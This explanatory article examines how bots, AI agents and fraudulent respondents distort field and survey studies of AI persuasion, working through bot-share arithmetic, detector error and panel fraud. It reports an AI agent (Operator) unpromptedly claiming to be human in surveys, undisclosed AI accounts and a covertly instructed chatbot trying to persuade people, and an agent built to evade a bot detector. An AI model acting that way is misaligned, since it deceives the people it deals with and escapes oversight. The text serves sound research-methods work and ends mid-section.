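# Checking that field studies of AI persuasion measure effects on people and not on bots

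## What does a field study of AI persuasion measure, and where can bots enter?

A field study of AI persuasion tests whether an AI system can change what people think or do in a setting they use for their own purposes, such as a discussion forum, a social network or a chat service. Researchers run these studies to learn how much AI systems could influence opinion outside the laboratory. The results show this only if the participants are people, which is hard to check online. Some forum accounts and some paid survey-takers are bots, meaning that software acts for them without a person deciding each action.

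Users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster whose mind changes awards the successful reply a "delta" and, as *Winning Arguments* (2016) explains, adds a note on how and why the view changed. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an abstract from a University of Zurich team, illustrates the forum with a thread in which a poster argued that teachers of subjects in high demand should earn more. A reply objected that unequal pay breeds resentment among colleagues, and the poster thanked the commenter for raising neglected factors and gave a delta. The team's own AI-powered accounts spent four months posting replies of the same kind on the forum. When one of those accounts earned a delta, the researchers knew that a language model, a program that generates text, had written the argument, but they did not know whether a person or a bot had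 written the thanks. A language model can produce a sincere-looking account of a changed mind as easily as it can produce an argument.

### How an experiment measures an effect

People change their minds for many reasons unrelated to AI. To isolate the AI's effect, experimenters randomly assign participants either to receive the persuasive message, called the treatment, or to join a comparison group that receives nothing or something neutral. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, so a later difference between them is the effect of the treatment, apart from chance variation.

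Askari, Chhabra and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing News Consumption on Social Media Platforms Using Large Language Models*, ran a study of this kind on Twitter. They selected 28,457 accounts that tweeted about sports, entertainment or lifestyle and randomly assigned each to one of three groups. For two weeks, one group received replies from accounts with female names and photographs, another received replies from accounts with male ones, and the control group received neither. The replying accounts ran GPT-2, an early language model. Each reply responded to the user's tweet, linked to a news site and urged the user to follow a news organization. The treated users later followed slightly more news accounts than the control group did.

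Some people randomly assigned to a treatment never receive it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some participants a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The subject never came up for four in ten of them. The intent-to-treat effect is the difference in outcomes between the randomly assigned groups, including people the treatment never reached. Dropping those people would bias the comparison, because people who talk to a chatbot about money and jobs probably differ from people who don't.

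Velez and colleagues put this effect at 0.034 standard deviations (SD), or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, which is tiny. A standard deviation measures how widely the answers to a question spread around their average. Dividing an effect by it lets readers compare studies that use different scales.

Random assignment spreads bots roughly evenly across the groups without removing them, so the comparison stays fair, but the measured effect is an average over people and bots together.

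### Survey experiments and field studies

Much of what researchers know about AI persuasion comes from survey experiments. Participants, who are usually paid, answer questions before and after they read a message or talk to a chatbot. The Zurich team objected that this setting is artificial, and that participants who are paid and know someone is observing them may behave differently from people arguing on their own time.

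Velez and colleagues make the more specific criticism that a survey experiment guarantees the persuasive conversation takes place, and so measures how persuasive a chatbot is once someone is already talking to it about the topic. In ordinary use that conversation may never happen. To test the difference, they took a random subset of the participants who had used an unmodified chatbot and gave them one openly persuasive conversation inside the final survey. It moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument. In principle, survey experiments could also underestimate persuasion in ordinary use, because a survey chatbot is unfamiliar and has only one conversation, while a commercial assistant is familiar to its users and can repeat its arguments for weeks.

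Evaluators want both kinds of study because a survey experiment estimates how much a system can persuade people who are paying attention, while a field study also reflects how often people pay attention. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) combines the two for advertising. It asked 1,168 paid raters how likely they were to click on ads made by human teams and human-AI teams, then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X and counted the clicks.

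Without safeguards, bots can enter both surveys and field studies. Payment gives survey participants a motive to have software answer for them. Field studies often pay nothing, but their accounts are frequently anonymous, and anyone running a bot there already had reasons to do so before the study began.

### Four kinds of suspect participant

Researchers often call any participant who produces odd data a bot. The word covers at least four different things.

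*Scripted bots* follow fixed rules. Many are useful and openly labeled. On r/ChangeMyView, for example, DeltaBot confirms each delta and keeps a leaderboard. A simple script fills in a questionnaire without processing what the questions mean, so traditional detection methods looked for random responding (Martherus, Podkul and colleagues, 2025, *How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys*).

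*AI agents* do not answer surveys at random. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, describe an agent as a language model plus a framework, a second program that operates a web browser. The framework sends the model a representation of the page, the model returns an answer and a command to click or type, and the framework executes the command. They ran nine combinations of model and framework through a full survey without human help, three of them on a local computer with electricity as the only running cost. In the spring of 2025, Martherus and colleagues had OpenAI's agent Operator complete a survey 100 times. When the prompt supplied a persona, the age Operator gave early in the survey matched the birth year it gave near the end in every run, but without a persona the two matched in only 28% of runs. When asked whether it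 was a human or an AI, Operator always said it was human, though no prompt had told it to.

*AI-assisted respondents* are people who use a language model for some of their answers. They may use it to translate, to improve their prose, or to finish sooner.

Bad data can also come from *people who misstate who or where they are*. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how Leib Litman, a cofounder of the survey company CloudResearch, investigated accounts with a record of bad data on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdwork marketplace. Litman's team showed the account holders pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English. Of the problematic respondents, 96% used the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for eggplant. The team then invited participants whose surveys looked automated to video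 interviews, and the interviewees were people. This work ran from 2018 to 2023, so it explains bad data from those years better than bad data from 2026, when anyone can download an AI agent.

Only scripted bots and AI agents are non-human. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) point out in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* that an agent can answer a survey about shampoo fluently and at length but has never used any. Similarly, an agent that reports a new opinion on basic income cannot vote. It is outside the target population, the group of people about whom a study makes its claim.

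AI-assisted respondents and people with false profiles can be persuaded, but including them still weakens a study's claim. An AI-assisted respondent's recorded answer is partly the model's, and the respondent may have read a machine summary instead of the treatment itself. Someone with a false profile may have read every word and changed their mind, but if they only pretended to be an American voter, a study of American voters has measured an effect on the wrong person, who may also have struggled with the English. Such a sample can support the claim that the treatment persuades people without supporting the claim that it persuades American voters.

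Published classifications divide the field a little differently, by what the language model does. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, distinguish three variants of LLM pollution. In *full delegation*, a person hands the whole study to an AI agent. In *partial mediation*, the person takes part with help from AI. There is no clear cutoff between the two, as when a person ticks the boxes and leaves the essay question to a chatbot. *Spillover* occurs when people behave differently because they expect AI to be present, and it involves no model. For example, a participant in a persuasion study who suspects that an argument comes from a machine might resist it, even if they would have accepted it from a neighbor. The scheme leaves out scripted bots and people with false profiles, since neither requires a language model.

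*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* adopts the same three pathways and ranks settings by risk. Tasks with a lot of writing are the riskiest, browser-based cognitive tests are an emerging weakness, and supervised or identity-checked studies are safer. It also raises the question of when AI help stops being contamination and becomes part of how people normally respond. If ordinary forum users in a field study draft their posts with a chatbot, they are part of the audience a real influence campaign would reach, and removing them would make the study less realistic.

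*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) further distinguishes agents that complete a survey after someone gives them the link from agents that keep their own accounts, undetected, in a survey company's panel, its pool of registered participants. The second task is much harder, so evidence that agents can do the first doesn't show that they can do the second. One author works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it, which gives them a stake in the dispute over how common agents are, but the distinction is sound.

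### Four places where bots enter

Bots can most obviously enter a field study as part of the audience that the AI tries to persuade. In their Twitter study, Askari and colleagues removed every account that scored above 0.60 on Botometer, a tool that rates how automated an account looks, before random assignment. Filtering at that stage is good practice because the treatment cannot yet have influenced who stays in. But they describe the remaining accounts as "non-bot", which the filter can't guarantee, since a bot that scored 0.50 would have stayed. Such a bot might ignore every reply and count as a person whom the message failed to persuade, or it might automatically follow any account it sees mentioned and count as a success.

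Even when every member of the audience is human, software can generate the outcome that researchers count. In *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media*, Seymour and Tully (2018) sent 90 machine-written posts to social media users, each with a tracked link. The tracking reports showed visits to all the links, but this did not establish a 100% success rate, because social networks send automated crawlers to open links and check them against blacklists. Seymour and Tully accepted 30% of the click-throughs as human because they had arrived through the network's own web application. Another 36% came from countries where such crawlers were unlikely to operate, so the paper reports a success rate between 30% and 66%.

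Bots can also distort survey answers. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Responses that failed their AI-detection tests averaged 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those that passed. On the platform with the most failures, excluding the failed responses lowered the average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was statistically indistinguishable from the average among people the researchers had tested in person. Some of the failed responses may have come from people who pasted in chatbot text and saw nothing wrong with it, so agents may not account for the whole drop.

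Many studies ask whether AI persuades better than people do, so they need examples of human persuasion, and bots can get in among those examples. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) compared deceptive emails by the share of recipients who clicked a link, and emails from AI and from human experts tied at 54%. The tie is informative because the researchers knew which emails the experts had produced. Researchers who collect comments from a forum can't be sure which ones people wrote. The Zurich team took its human baseline from the comments of other r/ChangeMyView accounts, while its own accounts posted AI comments there. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) counts 1,532 comments from 33 of the team's accounts across 1,515 threads, none marked as AI at the time. Another researcher who collected comments from the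 subreddit while those accounts were active could have included some of them as human writing.

AI text in the human comparison group tends to make the human and AI groups look more alike, hiding a real difference in either direction. *I understand your perspective* (2026) avoids this problem by using only comments from before 2016, but its human text is therefore ten years old. Hiring writers doesn't guarantee human text either. Rilla and colleagues cite an experiment in which up to 24% of crowd workers used a language model after the researchers had asked them not to.

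Bots can enter a field study as bystanders, writing other messages that participants read alongside the one under study. *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (2024) draws on an earlier staged discussion among 36 people and 30 bots. The bots made up 45% of the participants and wrote 2,566 of the 3,025 responses, or 85%. Any change of opinion among the people was real, but bots had written most of what they read. If bystander bots behave the same way around treated and untreated participants, random assignment keeps the comparison fair, and the result holds for a forum with that many bots. If they react to the treatment, by replying to the AI's comment or upvoting it, the measured effect includes their influence.

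## How does a share of bots change the measured effect?

When an audience contains both people and bots, a study's result is a weighted average of the treatment's effect on people and its effect on bots. The weights depend on the bot share π, the fraction of participants or accounts in the analysis that are bots.

Suppose the outcome is the percentage of participants who agree with a statement, and the treated group and the control group contain the same share of bots. The overall percentage in the treated group is (1 − π) times the percentage among its people, plus π times the percentage among its bots. The control group's percentage breaks down the same way. Subtracting the control group's total from the treated group's gives:

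measured effect = (1 − π) × human effect + π × bot effect

The human effect is the average change the treatment causes among people, and the bot effect is the average change it causes among bots. The formula holds regardless of why the bots answer as they do, as long as the bots don't also influence the people.

### Equal bot shares in both groups

If a message raises agreement among people by 10 percentage points and 20% of each group are bots, people contribute 0.8 × 10 = 8 points to the measured effect. The rest of the effect depends on how the bots respond to the message.

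| Change in agreement among bots | People contribute | Bots contribute | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Up 50 points | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Down 40 points | 8 | −8 | 0 |
| Down 50 points | 8 | −10 | −2 |

Bots that don't respond to the message dilute its measured effect. If 20% of participants are scripts that tick boxes at random in both groups, a study will measure a true effect of 10 points as 8. This estimate is too low but has the right direction. Bots that respond strongly in the same direction as people can nearly double the estimate. If they respond in the opposite direction, the study may find no effect, or may report that a message which persuades people backfires.

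The error in the estimate is the share of bots × (bot effect − human effect), so even a small share of bots matters when they respond very differently from people. Suppose only the treated accounts receive a link, 1% of people click on it, and 2% of the accounts are bots that open every link. The measured click rate is then 2.98% (0.98% from people and 2% from bots), about three times the human rate.

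Bots can especially easily obscure the effect on people when that effect is small. If 5% of a sample were bots and each moved by one full point, that would be enough to produce the 0.05-point effect that Velez and colleagues measured, even if no person had moved.

### Unequal bot shares

If the treated and control groups contain different shares of bots, a study can find an effect even when the treatment changed nobody's answer. Suppose 30% of people and 60% of bots answer yes to a question, with or without the treatment. If bots make up 10% of the control group and 20% of the treated group, 33% of the control group and 36% of the treated group will answer yes, so the study will measure an effect of 3 percentage points.

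- Control group: 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 60% = 33%
- Treated group: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 60% = 36%

The study reports a false gain of 3 points, which is the difference in bot shares (10 percentage points, or 0.1) times the difference between bots' and people's usual answers (30 points). If the treatment also has a real effect, the false gain is added to it.

Random assignment rarely produces a gap this wide in a large study. Such a gap usually arises after assignment, when something connected to the treatment changes who remains in the analysis.

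The share of bots in the treatment group can rise if bots engage more often than people do. Suppose researchers invite a treatment group of 900 people and 100 bots to talk to a chatbot, then analyze only those who reply. If 40% of the people and 90% of the bots reply, 360 people and 90 bots remain, and the bot share has doubled from 10% to 20%. Comparing them with the whole control group gives the same false gain as above. An intent-to-treat analysis avoids this error because it also counts those who didn't reply.

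Dropout does the same thing but is harder to repair. People get bored in a long conversation and leave before the final survey, while an AI agent may carry on to the end. The researchers can't add the missing people back because they have no final answers from them. The treated group can also end up with fewer bots than the control group if the chat window stops some bots that could have completed an ordinary questionnaire. The same arithmetic then produces a false loss.

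On a forum, moderators can also make the treated and control threads differ. They may ban bots that reply to the AI's comments, because replying makes those bots visible, while similar bots in the control threads stay quiet and avoid a ban. Moderators may also delete the AI's comment in threads where attentive users report it. If the researchers then drop those threads, they remove some of the most attentive people from the treated group only.

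### Sample size and comparisons between messages

Unresponsive bots also make a real effect harder to detect. The chance error in a comparison shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many participants. Since a share π of unresponsive bots multiplies the measured effect by (1 − π), the required sample grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − π)². A study that would need 1,000 participants without bots needs about 1,560 if 20% of them are bots and 4,000 if 50% are.

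Recruiting 1,250 participants would restore the original 1,000 people, but that is usually not enough. The 250 bots are still in the averages, where they add noise and no information about persuasion. How many more participants are needed depends on how much the bots' answers vary. The 1/(1 − π)² rule applies when they vary as much as people's. If every bot gave the average human answer, the bots would add no noise and 1,250 participants would be enough. In either case, a larger sample only brings the estimate closer to the diluted effect of 8 points, not to the 10-point effect on people.

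Bots distort the ratio between two effects less than they distort the effects themselves. Suppose one message moves people by 10 points and another moves them by 5, and researchers test both in a sample where 20% of every group are unresponsive bots. They will measure effects of 8 and 4 points, so the first message will still appear twice as persuasive as the second. Researchers who only want to know whether AI-written arguments outperform human-written ones can therefore tolerate some unresponsive bots in their sample.

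This stops working once the bots respond. If both messages move bots by 50 points, the measured effects are 18 and 14, and a message that is twice as persuasive to people looks only about 30% better. The ratio is also unreliable when the two effects come from different studies, since one panel or platform may contain more bots than the other.

### How language models respond to persuasion

Which of these cases applies depends on the bot effect. For bots that run on language models, the best evidence of this effect comes from simulations, in which researchers give a treatment to people, then ask a model to play those people or predict their answers. But an agent that someone uses to collect survey payments may have quite different instructions, or may infer which result the researcher expects and supply it. Simulations therefore show how models can respond to persuasion, but are weaker evidence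 of how the bots in a particular study did respond.

*AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) tested environmental messages on three audiences of about 1,200 each: American adults, simulated copies of those adults, and invented personas. Participants either read a fixed text or chatted with a language model for up to five rounds. After a non-personalized chat, intentions to behave sustainably, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.007 among the people, 0.107 among the simulated copies and 0.187 among the invented personas.

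If the bots were like the simulated copies, a bot share of 6% would account for half of the measured change. At 10%, the measured rise would be 0.017, about two and a half times the figure for humans alone. These changes compare answers before and after the message, with no untreated group, so some of each change may come from answering the same questions twice.

The simulated audiences also changed their answers to a question that a short chat should not affect. Before and after the message, Doudkin and colleagues asked participants about their existing use of single-use plastic. The average score stayed almost the same among people, but fell by 0.21 among the simulated copies and 0.17 among the invented personas. The researchers suspect social desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer that looks good.

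Larger collections of experiments also show that language models exaggerate effects. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to simulate people's responses in 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They then compared the simulated responses between experimental groups. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones but were systematically too large. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes a similar project by Cui and colleagues, in which GPT-4 reproduced between 73% and 81% of published main effects across dozens of psychological experiments. The simulated effects were again often larger than the human ones, and some were statistically significant where the original study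 had found no significant effect. If bots responded this way in a study where the treatment had no effect on people, they would account for the entire measured effect.

Some models are too hard to persuade, though. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView, where both replies answered the same post but only one had earned a delta. Eight language models played the original poster and judged whether each reply would change their view. Four accepted too many replies, three accepted too few, and one made both kinds of error about equally often.

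The sample was built so that human posters had accepted half of the replies. The published error rates imply that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted about 80% and GLM-4.7 about 33%. Neither model was good at picking out the replies that had persuaded people. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted 84% of the successful replies and 75% of the unsuccessful ones, while GLM-4.7 accepted 38% and 27%. GPT-5.5 agreed with people most often, but it did only modestly better than chance. Some of the disagreement may come from the human data, because a missing delta can mean that the poster never read the reply.

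When Chen and colleagues asked the models to judge as outside observers instead of playing the poster, all eight became more resistant to persuasion. The direction of the error in a real study could therefore depend on both which model the bots run on and how their operators prompted them. Researchers usually know neither, so unless they can estimate the bot effect in some other way, they can only set worst-case bounds on the human effect.

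Models can also respond to different features of a message than people do. On r/ChangeMyView, people were more likely to give a delta to a reply whose vocabulary differed from the original post's, a rough sign that it brought in new material. The models were less likely to accept such replies.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested two persuaders on participants simulated by language models. GPT-5 argued over four turns, while a script only repeated that the claim was true or that it was false. On a scale from 0 to 1, the script moved the beliefs of models with ordinary prompts by 0.076 more than GPT-5 did. The difference was 0.098 for models that also received a map of related beliefs. In one example about internet censorship, a simulated participant's belief stayed at 0.03 after GPT-5's arguments but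 rose to 0.92 after the script's repetition.

Moore and colleagues then compared the script with five recent commercial and open models as persuaders. The script ranked second at persuading simulated participants with ordinary prompts and first at persuading those with the map of beliefs. They did not test it on people, so they did not directly measure how much worse it would do with a human audience, but it seems unlikely to beat most of the leading models there.

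Bots in the audience could reverse a comparison between messages. Suppose that a careful argument moves people by 10 points and bare repetition moves them by 2, while the argument moves bots by 10 points and repetition moves them by 50. With 20% bots, the study would measure 10 points for the argument and 11.6 for the repetition. Researchers often recommend using simulated participants to rank treatments, because the absolute effects are too large. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) caution in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that such rankings are coarser than they look, and that finding out how much coarser requires human data.

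The simulated participants in the study by Moore and colleagues did well on another test. The researchers started them from the same beliefs as particular people and compared where each ended up. The average error was about 0.145 for simulated participants with ordinary prompts, and 0.151 when the researchers used another person with similar starting beliefs as the prediction. The test covered one topic and a small sample, but it suggests that a model can end up about as close to a person's final opinion as another person would, even if it is far too responsive to a bad argument.

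In a forum or on a social network, participants also see what others think, and models may respond too strongly to that as well. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, showed 341 people the opinions of several peers and let them revise their own. They then had 12 models simulate those people and gave them the same peer opinions. Eleven of the 12 models were more inclined than the people to move toward their peers. The correlation between how far an opinion was from the peers' opinions and how much it later changed was about 0.33 for people, and averaged 0.47 across the six models that did not reason before answering. The peers gave no arguments, so the experiment measures conformity more than persuasion. But if bots conform in the same way on a real platform, an AI-written comment with many upvotes might move them more than it moves people.

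Simulated participants also tend to vary less than people. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT 3.5 play 7,530 respondents to a long-running American election survey and rate how warmly they felt toward various social groups. The average ratings were close to the human ones, but individual ratings varied less. When the researchers estimated how characteristics such as age or party related to the ratings, 48% of their estimates differed significantly from those based on the human data, and 32% of those that differed pointed in the opposite direction.

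Giving a model more detail about a person makes its answers only a little more like that person's. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built "digital twins" of real people by giving a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions. Across 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, the twins' answers still varied less than the people's, and correlated only 0.20 with those of the person they were imitating. In real conversations, people differ widely in how easily they change their minds. Moore and colleagues found that about half of their human participants moved by an average of only 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale, while the rest moved by 0.44. If more uniform bots replace some of these people, a study may misjudge which groups a message persuades, even if its overall average is about right. Less varied answers can also shrink the standard deviation (SD), which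 makes the same change look larger in SD units.

Checking whether answers look realistic is a poor way to detect any of these errors. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used an experiment that tested 11 climate messages and exercises on 59,508 people in 62 countries. They had three small language models simulate every participant and compared the results with predictions from simple regressions fitted to the human data. The two methods were about equally accurate for individual answers, with average errors of roughly 25 points for the models and 23 for the regressions on a 100-point scale. For the treatment effects, the models were off by about 9 points and the regressions by about 4. These are absolute errors, so they don't show whether the models overestimated or underestimated the effects.

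Li and Ji also found that the simulated participants were too consistent. Among people, belief in climate change correlated only weakly (0.11) with how much they did in a task that planted trees. In GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers, the correlation was 0.39, and one way of prompting raised it to 0.75. Persuasion researchers often check a change in stated opinion against a change in behavior, since people may say they agree without acting on it. Bots that behaved like these simulations would tend to pass that check, because their reported opinions and actions would change together.

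## How many paid survey participants are bots?

The share of bots in a paid survey depends heavily on which platform supplies the participants. In measurements published by two research teams in 2026, the share of participants who looked automated ranged from 1% or less on some platforms to 41% on the worst. Some of that spread reflects real differences between platforms, and the rest arises because the teams used different tests, and a test for AI agents can also flag people.

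### How panels work and who profits from fraud

A client pays a survey company, which invites suitable members of its panel, gives each a small reward for finishing, and sends the answers to the client. Most online panels are opt-in, so anyone can join. An organization running a probability panel instead picks people at random from a list of the whole population and invites only them. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) explains that this random selection prevents fraudsters from volunteering.

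An opt-in panel rewards anyone who can finish surveys in bulk. Pew Research Center describes a hypothetical person who earns $30,000 a month by running five AI accounts. At $1 a survey, each account would have to complete 200 surveys a day. Members of Pew's own probability panel have one account each and take fewer than two surveys a month on average, so a member who left every survey to an AI agent would gain very little.

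People who take surveys in bulk also learn which answers keep them from being screened out. Pew Research Center reports that bogus respondents tend to answer yes whatever the question and disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers seek out those groups. In a persuasion experiment, respondents who agree with everything, whether they are treated or not, dilute the measured effect as unresponsive bots do.

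First-party panels make bulk fraud harder because they recruit their own members and track them from study to study. In Research Live's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, describes members with verified devices and participation records that go back months or years. This lets Prolific look for odd patterns across many surveys as well as within one. CloudResearch says in *AI bot threat to survey research* that its first-party panel, Connect, requires a government ID and a matching selfie before anyone can take a survey. Both companies are describing products they sell.

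A marketplace resells participants whom many other companies recruited. The client may not know which company supplied a participant or how carefully it checked them, and a person banned by one supplier may be able to return through another. In November 2024, Pew Research Center surveyed 11,114 people from one such marketplace, Lucid, and compared three ways of screening them:

- Trap questions about unlikely behaviors would have removed 18%.
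- An automated fraud check by CloudResearch would have removed 48%.
- Matching participants to a commercial voter file would have removed 64%.

These tests can also reject real people, so none of the figures is the share of participants who are bots. Pew Research Center notes that trap questions can confuse legitimate participants, and a real adult who never registered to vote may not appear in a voter file. The rejected share of the same sample can be 18% or 64% depending on the test, so a claim about how many participants are "bad" means little without a description of the test.

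### The people behind supposed bots

In the summer of 2018, researchers using Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) began to see a large increase in nonsensical answers, and many blamed bots. The Monkey Cage's *How the Venezuelan economic crisis is undermining social science research* (2018) reported that almost 25% of participants in one September study had connected from a foreign internet address or through a virtual private server, a rented computer that can hide a user's location. *Shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis* (2020) attributes the problem to people abroad who used such servers to take surveys meant for Americans.

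In *A Front Row Seat to the Data Quality Crisis in Online Research*, Moss describes how CloudResearch tested the two explanations by comparing participants who connected through about 60 suspicious locations with everyone else. The suspicious group gave much worse data, but all of them passed the tests for bots, including Captchas and "honeypots" (traps that a person never sees but a script may fill in). Almost all of them failed questions about American culture, including the eggplant question.

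The company offered suspicious participants $25 for a video interview. On the first call, Moss saw several men working at computers in a dim room, none of whom spoke enough English for a conversation. The next day Moss invited a supposedly different participant, and the same men appeared. The team went on to hold hundreds of interviews. Some interviewees worked alone, others belonged to organized groups, and one said that several members of a household shared an account.

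Jaffe, Moss and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All*, brought this work together in four studies over five years on platforms including MTurk and Lucid. They concluded that most of the data-quality problems came from fraudulent users outside the United States. The interviews alone are weaker evidence than they seem, because someone who runs a bot can also appear on camera, or can decline the invitation and not be counted. The survey answers are more convincing. The Association for Psychological Science reports that suspicious participants guessed a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number, a well-known human bias that a script ticking boxes at random would not show.

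This kind of fraud was common. Moss writes that of about 165,000 MTurk participants CloudResearch had vetted, 65,000 (39%) gave junk data. CloudResearch sells protection against such participants, so it benefits when researchers worry about them.

People also sell and rent out their accounts. *Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show?* (2025) describes Facebook groups where people sell MTurk accounts with a 95% approval rating and 5,000 completed tasks. Moss found Americans who rented their accounts to people abroad and split the earnings. The person answering from an account with a good record may therefore not be the person who earned it.

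### A survey company that faked its own data

Survey companies can also profit from fraud, because clients pay them for completed surveys. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million* reports that federal prosecutors charged eight people connected with two American market research companies, Op4G and Slice, in April 2025. Three of them had pleaded guilty by March 2026, according to the department's *Third Man Pleads Guilty*. WZID's *Rye man pleads guilty in multi million dollar fraud scheme* reports that the executive Frank Nappo also pleaded guilty, and that the fraud had at least 64 victims, including Google and several universities.

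The survey fraud at Op4G and Slice relied on people posing as participants. Ryan Stoudt, who ran sales at Slice, accepted this account in his *Plea Agreement* (2025) in the U.S. District Court, District of New Hampshire. From 2014, executives at Op4G paid employees, relatives and friends to take the same surveys repeatedly as different participants. They called these people "ants" and gave each one a set of unique links. One survey in 2020 sought adults with psoriasis or psoriatic arthritis who took a particular class of drug. The two companies billed more than $10 million for work that included fabricated data, and such work helped generate about 90% of their revenue over the last six years.

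Some clients discarded surveys that were finished too quickly or submitted repeatedly from one internet address. The conspirators knew about these safeguards, and told the ants how long to spend on each survey and how to answer the screening questions. They also told them to hide their internet addresses. The conspirators sometimes mixed the ants' answers with genuine ones, which they called "scrambling the eggs."

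Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026) describes how the fraud affected academic research. David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, had bought data from Op4G for a study of mindfulness. An FBI agent told Victorson that some of the company's data were real, but it was impossible to know how badly this study was affected. Victorson collected all the data again, and the main findings held, though the numbers changed slightly. Another team asked a journal to retract a 2023 study of social media and young adults with cancer because they could no longer trust its conclusions.

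No bot test would have stopped this fraud, and a persuasion experiment would have been especially vulnerable to it. An ant who took the experiment several times could have been assigned to both the treated and the control group. If the ant had read the message first, it would have influenced the ant's answers in the control group too, and the measured effect would have shrunk.

### Two measurements of AI agents

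AI agents are a newer concern. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in July and August 2025, recorded what they typed, copied and pasted, and found no agents. But under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk appeared to use a language model for at least one written answer, even though everyone in the study had an approval rating above 98%. Each group had only about 50 people, and Xu and Malkin had no independent way to confirm who had used AI.

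Two larger projects then looked for AI agents. Zhang and colleagues developed a set of AI-detection tests and ran them on seven platforms. Gordon and colleagues recruited 5,200 participants in 13 groups from ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026).

| | Zhang and colleagues | Gordon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents used to validate the tests | Three, with various prompts | Five, run 25 times each |
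| People used to validate the tests | People tested in person | Highly rated Prolific members |
| People wrongly flagged | 2.4% | None of 124 |
| Flagged on MTurk | About 40% | 11–16% |
| Flagged elsewhere | 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch | At most 1% |

Each validation has a different weakness. Zhang and colleagues could be certain that the people they tested in person were human, but supervised volunteers may behave differently from people at home. Gordon and colleagues used a Prolific detector that looks for signs of an automated environment during the survey. According to *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026), the human participants in the detector's validation came from Prolific's highest-rated members, who are probably easier to recognize as human than the average participant. If the detector wrongly flagged 2.4% of such people, a sample of 124 would still contain no false alarms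 about one time in 20.

The detector also caught all 125 agent runs, but these came from only five agents, each run 25 times and all given the same prompt. Runs of the same agent are close to copies of each other, so the result shows that the detector catches these five agents and is much weaker evidence that it would catch a sixth. Prolific's engineers built one of the five to avoid detection, which made the test harder than one with commercial agents alone. But Prolific also built the detector, and an outsider might try something its engineers hadn't thought of.

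Gordon and colleagues argue that even the participants they flagged were mostly old-fashioned scripted bots. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, those participants scored low on consistency, comprehension and honesty, while three AI agents that the researchers ran through the same survey outscored people on nearly every measure. This is good evidence about the bots they caught, but it doesn't rule out better agents that went undetected, since a detector that caught only crude bots would produce the same pattern.

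Prolific has a commercial interest in the result. It funded the study, two of the authors work there and a third used to advise it. The other authors are academics who told Retraction Watch that the company had not paid them. In *AI agent debate*, an open letter, Prolific's chief executive, Bradley, cites the study as evidence that the threat is still mostly hypothetical on the platforms researchers use. The abstract by Zhang and colleagues doesn't mention any company's involvement, but abstracts rarely list funding or interests.

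Gordon and colleagues also found that the type of panel affected data quality several times more than agents or AI-assisted answers did. Participants from first-party panels gave the best data, followed by those from hybrid platforms and then marketplaces. First-party panels cost more per participant but less per usable response. These results favor the company that paid for the study, but they fit the earlier evidence of fraud on MTurk and Lucid.

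### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

The share of participants that a detector flags is not the bot share. It includes people flagged by mistake and leaves out bots that the detector missed. Two numbers describe these errors: sensitivity, the fraction of bots that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate, the fraction of people that it flags. Together they give:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

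Rearranging this gives the bot share:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

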